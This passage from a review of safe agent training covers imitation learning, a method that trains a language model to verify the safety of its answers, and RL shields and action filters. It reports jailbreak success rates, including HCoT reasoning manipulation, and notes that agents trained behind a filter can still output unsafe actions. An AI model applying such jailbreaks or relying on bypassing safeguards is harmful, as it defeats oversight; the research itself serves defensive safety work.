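| Agent and teacher | Error, training tasks | Error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system, safe teacher | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| Linear system, unsafe teacher | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Quadcopter, teacher that avoids banned regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter, teacher that handles disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
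| Quadcopter, unsafe teacher | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Language model, safe teacher | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Language model, unsafe teacher | 15.77 | 16.93 |

The simulated quadcopter had to fly to a target position, and each new task was a new target. Its errors on training targets were small with every teacher. On new targets, its error was almost six times as large when it learned from the teacher that avoided banned regions as when it learned from the unsafe one. The language model filled in customer records in a simulated web browser, where the safe teacher would, for example, warn the user about an invalid email address. The model's error was 9.46 higher on new tasks than on training tasks with the safe teacher, and 1.16 higher with the unsafe one.

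These errors measure how closely the quadcopter imitated its teacher, not how often it had accidents. A quadcopter might make a large error but stay safe by flying round a banned region on the opposite side from its teacher, or it might follow its teacher closely and still clip a corner. Counting entries into banned regions would show how much of the larger error was a loss of safety. The banned regions also stayed in the same places for every target, so the experiment did not test whether an agent would recognise a banned region somewhere new.

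None of the agents learned from reward. An agent that imitates a safe teacher sees only the safe route, while one trained by reinforcement learning can enter a hazard and receive the penalty, so its safety may transfer better or worse than the imitator's. The theorem covers only disturbance handling in linear control, not hazard avoidance. Still, the language-model result suggests that the problem is not confined to simple control systems, and that training tasks varied enough to teach a skill may be too narrow to teach an agent to perform it safely.

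### Teaching a model to check its own answers

Safety training for language models often consists of showing the model examples of safe answers. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this can leave a model unable to tell whether an answer is safe. They asked models to classify answers as safe or unsafe and scored their classifications out of 100. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 71.1 before safety training and 53.9 after training on STAR-1, a set of safe examples, which was below the 60.4 scored by random guessing.

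SInternal trains the model only to judge answers. The model first writes eight answers to each of about 3,900 prompts, half of which are harmful requests. A stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then critiques selected answers and judges whether each is safe. For each harmful request, the researchers keep one safe and one unsafe answer, or discard the request if the model gave only one kind. They then train the original model on about 6,000 of these critiques, without showing it how to answer the requests.

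Zhang and colleagues tested the model on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model. The last two columns are for models that also went through reinforcement learning with a reward for safe answers.

| Attack | No safety training | STAR-1 | SInternal | STAR-1, then RL | SInternal, then RL |
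|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 44.4 | 18.4 | 6.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Fortress | 52.6 | 28.2 | 19.2 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Trotter | 54.0 | 49.0 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 21.7 |
| HCoT | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 62.0 |

WildJailbreak also supplied about half of the training prompts, so the other three attacks are better tests of whether the training carried over. SInternal did better than STAR-1 on all three, and the written critiques seem to be the main reason. When the researchers trained a model on the verdicts alone, Fortress attacks succeeded 46.8% of the time, almost as often as with no safety training.

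Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has internalised the safety rules. Its coverage has improved, since it does better against attacks that were not in its training, but HCoT, an attack that manipulates the model's reasoning, still succeeded in most attempts. The model also answered 98% of harmless requests in a test for needless refusals. This is some evidence of dependence, because it shows that the model did not become safer by refusing everything. A stronger test would use pairs of requests that differ only in whether an answer would do harm. The experiments did not test persistence, because they never offered the model more reward for an unsafe answer.

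The claim of internalisation is mostly a claim about the model's representations. SInternal raised the model's score for judging answers to 89.3, but Claude 4 Sonnet supplied both the correct verdicts for that test and the critiques used in training. The score therefore partly measures how well the model learned to agree with Claude 4 Sonnet.

It is also unclear how much the model uses this ability when it answers. In a separate analysis of its written reasoning under attack, the model checked the safety of its own answer in 50.4% of cases, up from 16.0% before training. When it checked, the answer was safe 99.2% of the time. But before training, the model's answers were also safe whenever it checked, so the checks may be more common on requests that are easy to recognise as harmful.

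The overall rates in the same analysis suggest that something else changed too. SInternal's answers were safe in 78.8% of cases, so they must have been safe in about 58% of the cases without a written check, compared with about 17% for the untrained model. SInternal may have been checking without writing it down, or it may have learned to refuse more often for some other reason. An evaluator could test whether the written checks matter by changing a verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" partway through the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

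### Shields

Instead of relying on what the agent has learned, a designer can add a shield, as in the blockers and the diabetes system described earlier. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a rule $\nabla$ that gives a set of allowed actions $\nabla(s)$ for each state $s$. The shielded policy changes the agent's action only when it has to:

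$$\pi_\nabla(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } \pi(s) \in \nabla(s) \\ \text{some action in } \nabla(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a shield in the corridor blocks any step into a hazard cell and makes the agent wait instead. If the hazard is in the top row, the route follower walks up to it and then tries to enter it at every step until the episode ends. The shielded agent never enters a hazard cell, but it also never reaches the goal, and its policy is as unsafe as before.

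A better shield would switch to a fallback, such as a separate controller that can take another route. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* shows that a system with a proven fallback never violates its constraints, provided it starts in a state that the fallback can handle. It also warns that a fallback can make the agent perform worse. The proof relies on a model of the environment, so it doesn't cover situations that the model gets wrong.

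Shields can also prevent accidents during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents learning to cross a grid where they can slip into lava. The shield calculates the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold, which keeps the agent some distance from the lava. Shielded agents soon earned high rewards with few violations. An agent without a shield also earned a reasonable reward but was still violating the constraint at the end of training.

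However, an agent that trains behind a shield may never learn to avoid hazards for itself. If the corridor's shield stops the agent in front of the hazard, the agent can't learn to tell the hazard from a wall, and training produces the agent that mistakes hazards for walls. If the shield instead moves the agent up to the top row whenever the middle row is blocked, an agent that always tries to go straight ahead scores 40, the same as one that chooses the detour, so its reward doesn't reveal the mistake.

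*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested for this kind of reliance by running trained agents with and without their shield. The researchers trained ten agents in each set-up, differing only in random seed, and found that only some came to need the shield. Agents were less likely to need it if training penalised them for triggering it. Agents trained with penalties instead of a shield succeeded with or without one.

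*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that an agent is too reliant on its shield when the shield is suddenly switched off. The paper instead makes the shield act less and less often during training, so that the agent gradually has to manage without it. This exposes the agent to hazards while it is still learning, so the method is suitable only in a simulator or where a violation does little damage.

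### Filters in the environment and filters in the policy

Many shields for robots are filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with such a filter. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, and the agent's network chooses an action without any information that the filter may change it. In the second, the filter is the last step of the policy, and the training algorithm accounts for the filter's effect when adjusting the network.

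Putting the filter in the environment and putting it in the policy give the same best possible return, and with some algorithms they lead to identical training. In both cases, the reward doesn't depend on how far the network's output exceeds the safe limit. If a robot's highest safe speed is 5 and its network outputs 6 or 60, the filter sets the speed to 5 either way, so the agent has no reason to prefer 6. With the filter in the environment, the estimated value of an action stops changing beyond the safe limit. With the filter in the policy, a small change in an unsafe output doesn't change the final action, so the algorithm gets no signal in that direction.

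In practice, this did more harm when the filter was in the policy. Markgraf and colleagues trained agents on four control tasks with an algorithm for which the two approaches differ. Without further changes, putting the filter in the environment gave clearly better returns on three of the tasks, and several runs with the filter in the policy failed to learn.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

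$$h = w\,\lVert u - u^{\text{safe}} \rVert^2,$$

where $u$ is the action the network asked for, $u^{\text{safe}}$ is the action the filter allowed, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $w = 0.1$, asking for a speed of 6 costs 0.1 points and asking for 60 costs 302.5, so the agent now has a reason to ask for less. With similar corrections, the filter in the policy did at least as well as the filter in the environment, but needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

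Wherever the filter sits, the network can still output unsafe actions. Markgraf and colleagues describe the first approach as learning an unsafe policy for a safeguarded environment. The second approach produces what they call a safe policy, but the filter is part of that policy, and removing the filter could leave an unsafe network. Penalizing corrections brings the network closer to safe behaviour, but the agent may still output an unsafe action if the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty.

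### When to judge the whole system

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that an agent's reliance on its filter is not a problem if the filter is also present during evaluation. That is reasonable if the filter will always run in deployment and the agent cannot bypass it. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, wants the car to avoid collisions regardless of which part of the software prevents them.

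The shield then needs the same scrutiny as the agent. If it recognises hazards by their red colour, it will let the agent walk into a blue one. It may also predict badly when the environment changes. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) studied simulated robots when properties such as friction or gravity could change without the robot being told. They argue that under such changes training for safety is not enough, so they combine it with a shield that estimates the current conditions from the robot's recent movements and leaves a margin for error in its predictions.

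The policy still matters, because it determines how often the system needs the shield. Suppose an agent tries to enter a hazard in 10% of episodes and the shield misses 1% of those attempts. The system then enters a hazard in 0.1% of episodes. If better training lowered the agent's attempts to 1% of episodes, the rate would fall to 0.01%. But if deployment brings a kind of hazard that the shield always misses, the system will enter that hazard as often as the policy tries to.

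The designer should therefore also test the policy in a simulator without its shield if the shield might fail or covers only some of the hazards, or if somebody may later move the policy to another robot or train it further. During ordinary use, the designer can record how often the shield intervenes. A sudden rise would be a warning, even before an accident, that the policy is operating in new conditions.
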